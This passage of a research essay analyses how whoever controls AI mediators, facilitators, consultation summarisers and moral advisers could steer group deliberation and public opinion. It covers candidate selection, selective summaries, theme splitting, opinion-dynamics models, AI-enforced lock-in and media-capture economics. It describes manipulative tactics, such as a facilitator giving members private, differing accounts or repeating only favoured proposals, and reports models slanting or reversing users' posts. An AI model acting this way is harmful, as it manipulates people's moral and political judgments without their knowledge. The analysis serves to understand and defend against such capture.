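| Simulated count | The voting rule, or the weight of each member | Nothing, unless the controller publishes the figures |
| Members' own ranking | Very little, if members can see all the votes | A real vote on the statements that remain |
| Criticism and revision | Which criticisms lead to changes | A new draft that takes up some of their points |

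*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* compared an AI mediator with human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, one randomly chosen member received some training, acted as mediator and was promised a bonus for writing popular statements. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. In further experiments, the gap between the larger and smaller side of a group grew by about eight percentage points after AI mediation, but did not grow when people only read one another's opinions. Dissenters were represented at least in proportion to their numbers. They made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

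These results come from a machine whose controllers wanted it to be fair, but some of them suggest why a dishonest controller would find it useful. Outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to express the writer's own opinion. In a trial with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, separate groups tended to move in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers looked for signs that slanted statements had caused such shifts and found none. An outsider who saw only the shifts could not have checked for this, because the check requires the members' original opinions and the machine's statements, which the controller holds.

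In their 2026 discussion of fairness, Tessler and colleagues examine the machine part by part. Someone has to choose the voting rule, which could give all members equal weight or deliberately amplify minorities. The reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, so their preferences would be counted wrongly. The generator had no mechanism to ensure varied candidates beyond a check for exact duplicates. Tessler and colleagues suggest remedies for several of these weaknesses but leave open who should train and run such a system. That question matters because a controller could exploit any of the weaknesses on purpose and, if someone noticed, describe the result as a known limitation.

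### Control over the candidates

Suppose a panel of five is discussing how much their town should spend each year on shelter for homeless people. The town now spends £2 million. The members think the right amounts are £2 million, £4 million, £5 million, £6 million and £8 million, and each prefers whichever option is closest to their own figure. If anyone can propose any amount, the panel settles on £5 million, because at least three members would prefer it to any higher or lower amount.

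Now suppose the mediator's controller wants high spending and has the generator draft statements only for £7 million, £8 million and £9 million. All the members vote honestly, and the mediator counts their votes correctly.

| Choice | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| £7 million or £8 million | 4 to 1 | £7 million |
| £7 million or £9 million | 4 to 0, one member indifferent | £7 million |
| £7 million or the present £2 million | 3 to 2 | £7 million |
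| £7 million or £5 million, if someone had drafted it | 1 to 3, one member indifferent | £5 million |

The panel recommends £7 million, though only one member would have preferred that to £5 million. Members see three well-written statements, and the winner looks like the moderate one. The Schulze method stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, but it cannot prevent this result because it chooses only among the candidates it receives and cannot detect that one is missing.

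Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power this gives to whoever sets the agenda. In their model, an official puts a single proposal to voters, who can take it or keep the status quo. The official can win with any proposal that the median voter likes better than the status quo. In the town, the median member wants £5 million and the status quo is £2 million, which is £3 million too low for her. She will therefore accept anything less than £3 million too high:

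5 + (5 − 2) = 8

Every amount between £2 million and £8 million beats the present budget. If the town already spent £4 million, the limit would fall to £6 million and a proposal of £7 million would lose. Agenda control is therefore strongest where people are most unhappy with things as they are, and that unhappiness is often why somebody has convened a panel. A controller who also describes what will happen without an agreement can raise the limit further. If the mediator convinced the panel that the shelters would otherwise close, even £9 million would win.

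In a later essay, *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) held that every political process involving voting is subject to some agenda control, but conceded that the 1978 model makes very restrictive assumptions. One is that voters get no second offer. If the median member expects another round, she can reject £7 million and wait for something better. The official must also know, or guess, what voters will accept. An AI mediator makes this much easier, because its reward model is built to predict how each member will rank a proposal. A controller could use those predictions to find the statement closest to its own view that the group would accept.

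Few moral questions can be reduced to a single number. The panel might also disagree about whether shelters should admit people who have been drinking. With two or more such issues, there may be no option that beats all the others. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that someone who controls the order of a series of votes can then lead voters who vote honestly and don't look ahead to almost any outcome.

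The Habermas Machine experiments made agenda control slightly easier than it is in the 1978 model. Members ranked statements against one another but never against having no statement, so a slanted winner would not have needed to beat the status quo. But members also rated how strongly they agreed with each statement, and low ratings would have shown that they disliked the whole set. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recounts an objection by the critic Volpe that Habermas never held that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Whether or not Volpe is right about Habermas, a panel that can report disagreement has a way to escape a bad set of options.

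### Facilitators in live discussions

An AI system can also take part while a group is talking. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments from November 2025 in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. Each group held three five-minute discussions, each covering a different set of three charities. A group's choices counted more towards the final payout if its members agreed more closely afterwards. The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators. In the second, 675 people had one discussion without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarised, and one with a facilitator that intervened when it detected problems such as premature agreement.

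The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because the groups already agreed so closely, but they did affect where the money went. People gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the intervening facilitator than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Three charities shared each budget, so the average share was a third, and 5.5 points is about a sixth of that.

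In the transcripts, facilitators often repeated the splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones. This may explain what happened, because a tidy summary could make an unusual proposal look like a serious option or give members a number to start from.

When participants compared their three discussions, they tended to prefer those with a facilitator, and many praised it for making sure everyone was heard. But members' shares of the conversation were no more equal with a facilitator. Parisi and colleagues warn that people trusted the process more in the same conditions where facilitators influenced the outcome. Ratings given straight after each discussion only weakly support the finding of greater trust. On a five-point scale for feeling heard, the average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind of facilitator.

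Nobody had told the facilitators to favour or oppose any charity, so this was not capture. The researchers also describe their analysis of steering as exploratory. Comparing nine charities under two facilitators creates many chances for a difference to arise at random, although these two differences were large enough to make that unlikely (p < 0.001). That figure would overstate the certainty if the test treated members of the same group as independent. The experiments included no human facilitators, who might have shifted the money just as much by summarising. They do provide evidence that a facilitator can move real money by choosing which proposals to repeat. A controller could have the facilitator repeat only proposals that suit the controller, all of them really made by members of the group.

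It is less clear how much an AI facilitator can change a group's decision when it tries. Two other experiments gave groups a task with a right answer and gave each member some information that the others lacked. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator drew out the least active members, and groups shared more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final choice. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose among job candidates. AI facilitation raised the share of groups that agreed on the best candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%. Differences in the tasks or in how the facilitators behaved may explain the different results.

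The facilitator in the hiring experiment summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and played devil's advocate, without knowing which candidate was best. A controller with a preferred answer could have the facilitator encourage only the quiet members who seem to agree with that answer, or play devil's advocate only against the option the controller dislikes. In one version of the experiment, the facilitator wrote to each member privately. A dishonest facilitator could do the same and give each member a different account of the discussion.

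Private prompts are already in use. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford video platform that privately encourages quiet participants to speak and can suggest the arguments the group has discussed least. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. Suggesting the least-discussed arguments seems fair, and an organiser can announce that rule beforehand. But if a controller replaced the rule with a list of favoured arguments, the prompts would look no different to participants.

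### Consultations and their summaries

Thousands of people may reply to a public consultation without meeting, and many officials will read only a summary of the replies. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise these replies. For its study of minority opinions, 1,000 Americans answered a question about tariffs and another 1,000 answered one about how AI had changed their lives. They also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. A separate model, trained on human ratings, then scored how well a summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

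Every model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers instead used software to find unusual opinions, they identified mostly different people but still found gaps, averaging 0.03 and 0.04. The gap between randomly formed groups was only 0.001 to 0.002. The exact sizes are uncertain because the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48).

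The Habermas Machine gave minorities extra weight, but only after they had criticised its first draft, which people who reply to a consultation usually can't do. The bias in summaries seems unintended, but it would help a controller who wanted to remove an opinion. If summaries often lose minority views by accident, an official who notices one missing has little reason to suspect that anybody removed it.

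A controller can also steer deliberation through the choice of themes. Consult generates the themes for each question, then sorts the replies into them. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures and found it generally good at sorting. It scored 0.76 on the F1 measure, according to the Digital Government Hub, and had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked. But the evaluators work for the unit that built Consult, and accurate sorting does not show that the themes are fair.

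Suppose 1,000 people reply to a proposal, and 400 object mainly on grounds of safety and 300 mainly on grounds of cost. If the tool gives each objection one theme, safety ranks first. If it splits safety into infection, staff training and premises, with about 133 replies each, cost ranks first. Every reply is still under a correct heading, so a check of the sorting would find no errors. Experts who review the themes could catch this if they still read enough replies, but the UK government hopes AI will save officials 75,000 days of manual analysis a year.

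The same body often chooses the question, the briefing material and the summary. In Scotland, the government that planned to regulate cosmetic procedures also wrote the consultation and analysed the replies, as is normal for consultations. It used another government's tool for the analysis. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* discloses that AI helped to analyse the written comments, but an outsider would need the replies to check the themes drawn from them.

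In early 2025, local officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents how to improve the area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part through Polis, a website where participants vote on one another's short statements. Because residents could write the statements, officials had less control over the options than the controller of a system that generates them would have. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then summarised the results. Steering the outcome would have been easiest at that stage, or when deciding which statements to allow on the site.

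Companies consult the public about their own products too. In October 2023 Meta commissioned a forum on AI chatbots, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta chose the subject and could decide what to do with the answers. Stanford's method, as Gelauff and colleagues describe it, relies on balanced briefing material and opinion polls before and after the discussion. Participants do not have to agree on a joint text, so there is no text for a mediator to slant. Dividing the work between Meta and Stanford makes steering harder for either of them, but a company can still avoid subjects on which it expects unwelcome answers, much as officials in Zeguo decided which projects residents could rank.

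### Defences and the attacks they leave open

Letting members vote on the final text stops a controller from imposing a statement that most members like less than the status quo. The town's mediator could still win approval for £7 million, because three of the five members prefer that to £2 million. Letting members reject every statement and ask for new ones would help, and so would publishing how strongly they agree with the winning statement.

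A vote also gives little protection against vague wording. Tessler and colleagues note that a machine that seeks approval from a very large group might produce short, bland statements. Nearly everyone on the panel could approve a statement that the town should do more for homeless people, leaving whoever interpreted it later to decide how much more.

Tessler and colleagues also propose showing members the rankings the reward model predicted for them, so they can correct mistakes. Suppose the town's generator honestly drafts statements for both £5 million and £7 million. The £5 million statement should win by three votes to one, with the member who wants £6 million indifferent. If the reward model wrongly predicts that the members who want £5 million and £6 million prefer £7 million, the £7 million statement wins the simulated vote by three to two. The member who wants £5 million would spot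 that mistake at once.

Correcting predictions cannot add a statement that the generator never drafted. Members also have to trust that the machine counts the same rankings it shows them. A controller could publish all the rankings under pseudonyms so that anyone could repeat the count. But few people will check the order of 32 similar statements, so the display should highlight the pairs that decided the result.

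The best defence against control over the candidate statements is to let members propose their own. Any member of the town panel could defeat £7 million by proposing £5 million, or even £6 million, which would win by four votes to one. But someone first has to notice that an option is missing, which is easy with sums of money and much harder with a moral argument that nobody in the group has thought of. Members would also need the right to amend the question, because otherwise they could only propose answers to the one they were given.

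In large groups, members cannot rank every proposal, so someone has to select and combine them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and to suggest more. Participants contributed over a thousand statements. The researchers removed some, merged similar ones and reworded the results for use in training. They disclosed these steps, but a controller could use them to weaken a popular proposal. When delegates such as Habermolt's agents, which Low and colleagues describe, propose statements, a bias in the underlying model could affect many of their proposals at once. Letting anyone submit proposals also gives organised participants a way to manipulate the result.

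For very large groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest deliberating in layers. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. Sets of ten tables would then look for common ground, and finally all ten sets would do so together. Residents could inspect the statements at each level, which would make tampering easier to see than in a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

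Deliberating in layers gives whoever assigns the seats a new way to steer the outcome. If every level followed its majority, a view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six groups, or 216 of the 1,000 residents. The Habermas Machine does not simply follow majorities, so the effect would probably be smaller. A controller who had read people's opinions before seating them could still place supporters where they count most. The organisers could easily prevent this by drawing lots for seats in public.

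## How small biases spread through a society and persist

People who never open a chatbot still read posts and hear arguments that others prepared with one. Whoever controls a chatbot can therefore influence many more people than its users, as long as those users keep talking to everyone else.

### Small edits to what people write

Tsirtsis and colleagues traced Grok's slant on abortion to one line of its instructions. They also studied AI tools that help people write social media posts. They gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked for posts that kept the writer's voice and meaning. Software scored the stance of each text before and after the models rewrote it, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

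Most of the edits shifted posts in a consistent direction. When Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, edited posts on six topics to improve them, it made them more favourable to five, including feminism and abortion, and less favourable to atheism. Some edits reversed the writer's meaning. For example, one model turned a post mocking climate change as a hoax into a call for climate action. The researchers left such reversals out of their main results because few people would publish them.

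These biases seem unplanned, but a controller could easily introduce them on purpose. When the researchers added a line to Gemma's system prompt telling it to support conservative or liberal views, its edits shifted in that direction. As the line became more conservative, the tilt in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. The scores are rough, since the software that produced them classified between 82% and 93% of human-written texts correctly, depending on the topic.

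### A model of how the bias spreads

To work out what such edits do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists have used since 1990. In each round, people average their initial view with what they hear from others. The AI edits every message on the way:

x_i(t+1) = λ × x_i(0) + (1 − λ) × Σ_j W_ij × y_j(t)

y_j(t) = m × x_j(t) + (1 − m) × ν

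The symbols mean the following:

- x_i(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, between 0 and 1, and x_i(0) is that person's initial view.
- λ is the weight people give their initial view. It can differ between people, but here it is the same for everyone.
- W_ij is the weight person i gives to person j's messages. Each person's weights add up to 1.
- y_j(t) is person j's opinion as others receive it, after the AI's edit.
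- ν is the opinion the AI treats as neutral and leaves unchanged.
- 1 − m is the strength of the pull, the share of the distance to ν that each edit covers.

If everyone also has the same total influence on others, the average opinion in the long run depends on only a few numbers:

immediate shift = (1 − m) × (ν − average initial opinion)

long-run shift = immediate shift × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

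Suppose the average initial opinion on some moral question is 0.40, the AI's neutral point is 0.80, each edit moves a message 10% of the way to that point, and people give their initial view a weight of 0.2. The immediate shift, the average change the AI makes to people's messages at the start, is 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.04. The long-run shift is 0.04 × 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 0.11, which raises the average opinion to 0.51.

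Each edit would look small on its own, but the effect grows because the AI keeps editing opinions that its earlier edits have already moved. The average reaches 0.43 after one round and 0.46 after two, and it passes 0.50 in the seventh. A pollster might well then report that opinion had turned in favour, although an average above 0.50 does not prove that most people are in favour.

The result depends heavily on how firmly people hold on to their initial views:

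| Weight on initial view | Multiplier | Long-run shift | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

With a 10% pull, discussion amplifies the bias only if the weight people give their existing opinions is below about 0.47. People are probably more attached to a lifelong conviction about abortion than to a first opinion about embryo screening, so a controller would have the most influence over new moral questions.

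### Simulations on real networks

The formula assumes that everyone uses the AI and that its pull is a simple fraction. Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in simulations on part of Twitter's network, with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million connections. They applied the pattern of edits they had measured for Gemma to the posts of a randomly chosen share of users. Simulations on parts of Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

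When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion moved in the AI's direction for every mix of initial opinions and every level of attachment the researchers tried. The shift was largest, at 8.9 times the immediate bias, when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. Even that can be a modest change if the immediate bias is small.

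These results depend on several assumptions. The AI's habits never change, and in the main simulations neither do people's. Nobody reacts against a message by moving the other way, and the simulations include no newspapers or outside events. The researchers also tried a version in which people with strong opinions used the AI less, and in which attachment to one's initial view weakened when others disagreed. The average opinion moved further towards the AI's side when opinionated people stopped using the AI more readily, so their abstention may not protect everyone else. Attachment could only weaken in this version, so it doesn't represent backlash either.

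*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes that experiments have validated the Friedkin–Johnsen model for small and medium-sized groups. That is some reason to take the model seriously, but those groups are much smaller than a country. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform. Their results so far show how a small bias could grow, but they don't measure how much any existing bias has moved public opinion.

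### Why the shift could outlast the bias

In the model, the effect of steering fades once the steering stops, because people never forget their initial views. If the controller stopped biasing the edits in the worked example, the average would fall back to about 0.41 within ten rounds and eventually to 0.40.

This would change if people's starting points moved too. Wang, Sennhed and colleagues (2026), in *Intransigence or compromise*, study a chain of Friedkin–Johnsen discussions in which the final opinions from one become the initial opinions of the next, with a vote in between. They prove that opinions always settle on any fixed network where everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly. Their model has no AI, but the worked example can be extended in the same way, with each generation starting from the average that the previous one reached. If the AI's pull stays the same,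 the average rises from 0.40 to 0.51, then 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and keeps approaching the AI's neutral point of 0.80. If the controller stops after the first generation, the average stays at 0.51, because later generations start there instead of at 0.40.

Real societies are probably somewhere in between. Children learn many of their moral views from adults, but they also read old books and argue with grandparents.

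### How a captured society could stay captured

Someone who suspects that her AI moral adviser is biased may well ask the adviser about it, or use it to look up its critics or compare it with a rival. In a 2026 essay, Forethought argues that this kind of dependence makes both good and bad reasoning self-reinforcing, because good tools and information help people recognise what would further improve their reasoning, while bad ones make this harder. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution as a case where reasoning kept improving, and cults that make members cut off doubting relatives as a case where it kept getting worse. The essay doesn't measure this effect, and it leaves open which direction AI will take. It implies that the first widely used moral advisers matter more than later ones, because they shape what users expect from an adviser.

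Training provides a second loop. Models learn from text and ratings that people produce, and people increasingly produce them after talking to models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of users and one AI adviser who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. The AI learns from the users' beliefs, and the users treat its answer as independent evidence although it partly repeats what they told it. They therefore count their own beliefs twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence. The group ends up certain of a wrong answer if

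number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

Trust of 1 means giving the other party's stated confidence full weight. With 100 users and trust of 0.12 on both sides, multiplying the number of users by the two trust values gives 1.44, and the group goes wrong. If trust is 0.08, the result is 0.64 and the group finds the truth. For a chatbot with millions of users, a worryingly low level of trust would be enough for the group to go wrong, though Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to scale down their trust as groups grow.

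The researchers also looked for the loop in records of real conversations with GPT models. After some new versions came out, the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower, but in other cases it increased. A new version may also attract different users or tasks, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Repeatedly retraining a model on opinions it has influenced does not always produce a stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that retraining stabilizes if, among other conditions, the model influences people only weakly, and that under strong influence a stable model may not exist. Even a stable model may be wrong, since it may simply fit opinions it helped to create. All of this can happen without anyone steering the process, but a controller would push it in a chosen direction and could later blame the result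 on the training data.

Critics would lose standing as opinion moved. In the worked example, someone with an opinion of 0.30 starts 0.10 below the average and ends up 0.21 below it without changing her mind. Her neighbours may start to see her as an extremist, and an adviser that summarises mainstream opinion would accurately describe her as one.

The public may eventually endorse what the controller did. A government that had used a chatbot to turn citizens against assisted dying could commission an honest poll, find that most people agreed with the chatbot, and cite this as proof that the chatbot reflected their values. People often approve in hindsight of whatever formed them, including good schools, so their approval is not worthless. But it can't show that they knowingly accepted the influence, because the influence helped produce the approval. The views of similar people who had never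 been exposed to the chatbot would be better evidence.

### Accurate tools for the rulers

It matters a great deal whether the controller is also misled by its own steering. Forethought describes a future in which powerful companies and countries pollute public information so badly that their own AI systems, trained on it, mislead them too. They would then make mistakes that might bring them down. In another future Forethought describes, a ruling group keeps accurate tools for itself and leaves everyone else confused indefinitely. Forethought doesn't know which is more likely or more worrying.

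The second arrangement looks more durable because the rulers could see trouble coming, but it has weaknesses. Somebody has to maintain two versions of the tool, and anyone who has used both can reveal the difference. The rulers' version would also need to be honest about facts but not about ethics. If it reasoned well about both, it might tell the rulers that what they were doing was wrong, although they could ignore it.

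### What could correct it

Forethought argues that the more a ruler distorts moral deliberation, the more people will oppose it and the fewer will help. AI can replace many of these helpers, but even a small staff may include someone who exposes the distortion. Exposure only works if people believe the defector, and some will ask the captured AI adviser whether they should.

People can compare what they are told at home with foreign sources, but only if they want to look. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone had little effect, because most students did not seek out politically sensitive news. When the researchers also encouraged them for a time to read foreign news, many kept reading it afterwards and their political attitudes changed. Those who control a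 society's AI might therefore leave foreign chatbots legal and lose very little influence, as long as nobody felt any need for them. Finnveden adds in *Project ideas* that some people may ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, and communities may press members to do so. If those views are correct, the filter could stop them from ever finding out.

People tend to correct factual errors that cause visible failures, though often slowly. Soviet officials backed Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics for decades before poor results and scientific criticism ended his influence in the 1960s. Moral errors may cause fewer visible failures, partly because the people who make them seldom suffer the consequences. If a society wrongly decides that prisoners, farm animals or future generations matter little, its members can go on living comfortably. The victims may be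 unable to complain, and those who can may be dismissed because of the same error. Observers also need some moral view to recognise the suffering as a failure, and the controller may have changed that view. Finnveden thinks that bad habits of reasoning may go uncorrected, and that this danger is greater where there are few objective standards, as in ethics.

Some moral errors have visible consequences. People rebel against treatment they find intolerable, and many moral arguments rest on factual claims that can turn out false. A campaign against assisted dying based on predicted abuses would weaken if another country allowed the practice and the abuses didn't occur.

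Generational change corrects biases more slowly but has a better record. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to show that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born before or after. The indoctrination lasted a lifetime but did not pass in full to the next generation. That recovery followed a lost war and the replacement of the regime that ran the schools, so it doesn't show that young people correct a captured society on their own. Children who learned about right and wrong from the same adviser as their parents would have less basis for questioning their parents' views.

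Exposing a bias can break the feedback loop by reducing trust. In Qiu and colleagues' model, users need not abandon the adviser. With 100 users, a fall in trust from 0.12 to 0.08 would be enough if the AI's trust in them fell equally. But distrust can also spread to trustworthy tools, or send people to an adviser that flatters their own side. Noticing a bias may not be enough to resist it. In Fisher and colleagues' budget experiment, people who noticed the bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't. People and institutions do adapt to deception, but Forethought worries that AI may change what they have to adapt to much faster than they can adapt.

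### From capture to lock-in

For capture to end in lock-in, the controller would have to keep control of the tool, pass its aims to its successors and hold off all of these correcting forces for as long as the values were to last. No past regime has done this permanently. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove the usual reasons for failure. Rulers die, but an AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely, using stored copies of the original to check later versions for drift. Successors may disagree with the regime, but rulers might one day design them to approve of it, and would then hardly need to watch them. Rebellions and avoidable mistakes would become rarer. The remaining threat would be other countries, so the regime would need either to dominate the world or to be very easy to defend.

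*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions could use artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can, to pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years. This would require controllers who can make the AI reliably pursue the goals they choose. Steering people with a chatbot gives much less control than designing them, because people who already exist have memories, families and other sources of advice.

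In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single AI power would suddenly take over. He also complains that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. This complaint also applies to capture, because a body with the power to protect everyone's moral reflection would be an obvious target.

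Capture might not need to last long to have permanent effects. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for only ten years but uses that time to secure its power for the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Similarly, if a steered majority lasted just long enough to approve a constitution that AI systems then enforced, the constitution would remain in force after people had changed their minds.

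## Whether many competing or decentralised tools prevent capture

If everyone in a country consults the same moral adviser, someone can steer them all by making a deal with its owner. If people consult several advisers with separate owners, that person has to deal with every owner, and the total effort may outweigh the benefit.

### The cost of silencing every outlet

Besley and Prat's *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006) calculates the cost of capturing newspapers and broadcasters. In the model, the media may find proof that a government is bad, and the government can pay them to suppress it before an election. Readers want news, so the outlets that report the story share the market equally. If five report it, each earns a fifth of what a lone outlet would.

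An outlet's silence costs much more than a fifth of the market, however. One report is enough to inform every voter, so the government gains nothing unless all five outlets keep quiet. An outlet that expects the other four to take the money knows that it could break the story alone and win the whole market. The government therefore has to pay every outlet what it would earn as the only honest one, and capture is worthwhile only if

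number of outlets × price of each ≤ benefit of capture

Suppose the same holds for moral advisers. If being the only honest adviser is worth 10, and steering the whole country is worth 45 to a controller, then the controller will buy four advisers for a total of 40. If there are five, buying them all would cost 50, so it will buy none. Adding the fifth adviser therefore protects the users of all five.

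The price also depends on how easily the government can reward an owner. If bribery laws make the government spend 2 for every 1 that reaches the owner, each adviser costs 20 and it can afford only two. An owner with other businesses is usually cheaper to bribe, because the government can do those businesses a favour instead.

Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief in the 1990s, kept records of his bribes. Besley and Prat note that he paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians. But he had not bought Canal N, a small cable channel. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and the government fell within months.

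Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Heads of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where newspaper ownership was concentrated and 5.3 years elsewhere. This fits the model, but Besley and Prat warn against a causal reading. Long-serving rulers may have concentrated the press themselves.

### Counting independent controllers

Now suppose the five advisers run on two base models, and each model's developer will also cooperate for 10. The controller can then steer all five advisers for 20.

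| Arrangement | Developers to buy | Cost | Worthwhile at 45? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five advisers, each on its own base model | 5 | 50 | No |
| Five advisers on two base models | 2 | 20 | Yes |
| Ten advisers on two base models | 2 | 20 | Yes |
| Ten advisers on five base models | 5 | 50 | No |

Users' protection depends on the number of independent points of control, meaning the smallest number of parties that could together steer everyone. Companies that build on a base model can only partly offset its leanings with their own instructions.

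Entry costs help explain why there may be many advisers but few base models. In a version of Besley and Prat's model where outlets decide whether to enter, a market worth 10 to honest suppliers can support ten of them if each spends 1 to enter, but only two if each spends 4. Base models cost far more to develop than the products built on them. However, base-model developers also earn money from programming and other work, so more of them can survive than moral advice alone would support.

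The model is also too optimistic about moral advisers because an honest adviser informs only the people who ask it, whereas an honest newspaper can inform a whole electorate. A controller can therefore gain a lot by capturing only the largest adviser. If that adviser has 60% of all users, steering it is worth 27 of the 45 and still costs only 10.

Besley and Prat also assume that outlets print only what they can prove, as Canal N could with its video. An adviser can prove that a rival misreported a statistic, but not that the rival gave too little weight to the fears of disabled people. If users can't recognise honest moral advice, they won't switch to the adviser that gives it, so advisers lose less by accepting a controller's offer. If being the only honest adviser were worth 1 instead of 10, it would take 46 independent advisers to make capture unprofitable.

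### What rivals reveal

A rival adviser can mention what another has left out. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, showed that competition among persuaders can increase or reduce the information their audience receives. If each persuader can always supply whatever the others omit, competition never leaves the audience worse informed than collusion would.

In the calculation about Ruth, the undecided voter, her adviser got her to act on 60 claims out of 100 by arguing for all 30 true ones and for 30 false ones. A second adviser that wanted her to act as rarely as possible would gain by exposing the false claims. It might also cast doubt on some true ones, but then the first adviser would gain by proving them. If each can prove whatever the other leaves out, neither can keep misleading her, and Ruth ends up acting on only the 30 true claims.

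This works because the two advisers want opposite things. If both wanted her to act, neither would have reason to expose the false claims, and she could still act 60 times. Separate companies whose owners share a moral outlook, or fear the same government, may give users very little protection.

*Competition in Persuasion*, a laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye, found that two competing persuaders revealed more in total than one. The persuaders spoke in turn and in public, so the second knew what the first had revealed. Chatbots usually advise people in private, where a rival chatbot has no access to the advice it would need to correct. Ruth could get round this by pasting one chatbot's answer into another and asking what is missing.

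A user might benefit from competition between moral advisers even if she consults only one. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) analyses a listener who deals with only one persuader but can choose which. If the persuaders are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences, competition to be chosen gives the listener the full value of their information. But the persuaders must first commit to rules about what they will reveal. Moral advisers would have to do the same, and users would need some way to tell whether the advisers were following their rules.

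### Advisers that agree with their users

Some people prefer an adviser that agrees with them to an honest one. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, studied what happens when readers enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed and newspapers can slant stories without printing anything false. In their example, one newspaper reports a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3% under a headline about recession fears, with a picture of a queue for benefits. Another reports that unemployment "inched up" and quotes a cheerful investment strategist.

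If readers disagree, competing newspapers divide the market and slant towards opposite extremes. Someone who reads only one newspaper may be worse informed than under a monopoly, while a conscientious reader who compares several can offset their slants. If readers all share a belief, competition makes newspapers cheaper but no more accurate. They all slant the same way, so even a conscientious reader learns nothing from comparing them.

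That second result is worrying for moral reflection. Competing advisers in a slave-owning society would have had little commercial reason to question slavery, since most paying customers accepted it. A controller that wanted to preserve such a consensus would have little need to pay advisers to support it.

Bias can also arise even when readers sincerely want the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, explain that people judge a source partly by whether it matches what they already believe, so firms slant their reports toward those beliefs to look reliable. Competition between independently owned outlets can reduce this bias. The bias is also milder when readers get independent evidence of the truth, but they may never get such evidence on purely moral questions.

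Flattery alone is not capture, but it gives each owner users who trust its adviser and seldom look elsewhere. The owner could later steer those users on questions where they are undecided.

### How similar the models are

Comparing advisers is most useful if their errors differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended requests to a range of language models and reported that models from different companies often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. In its best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to fall into two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

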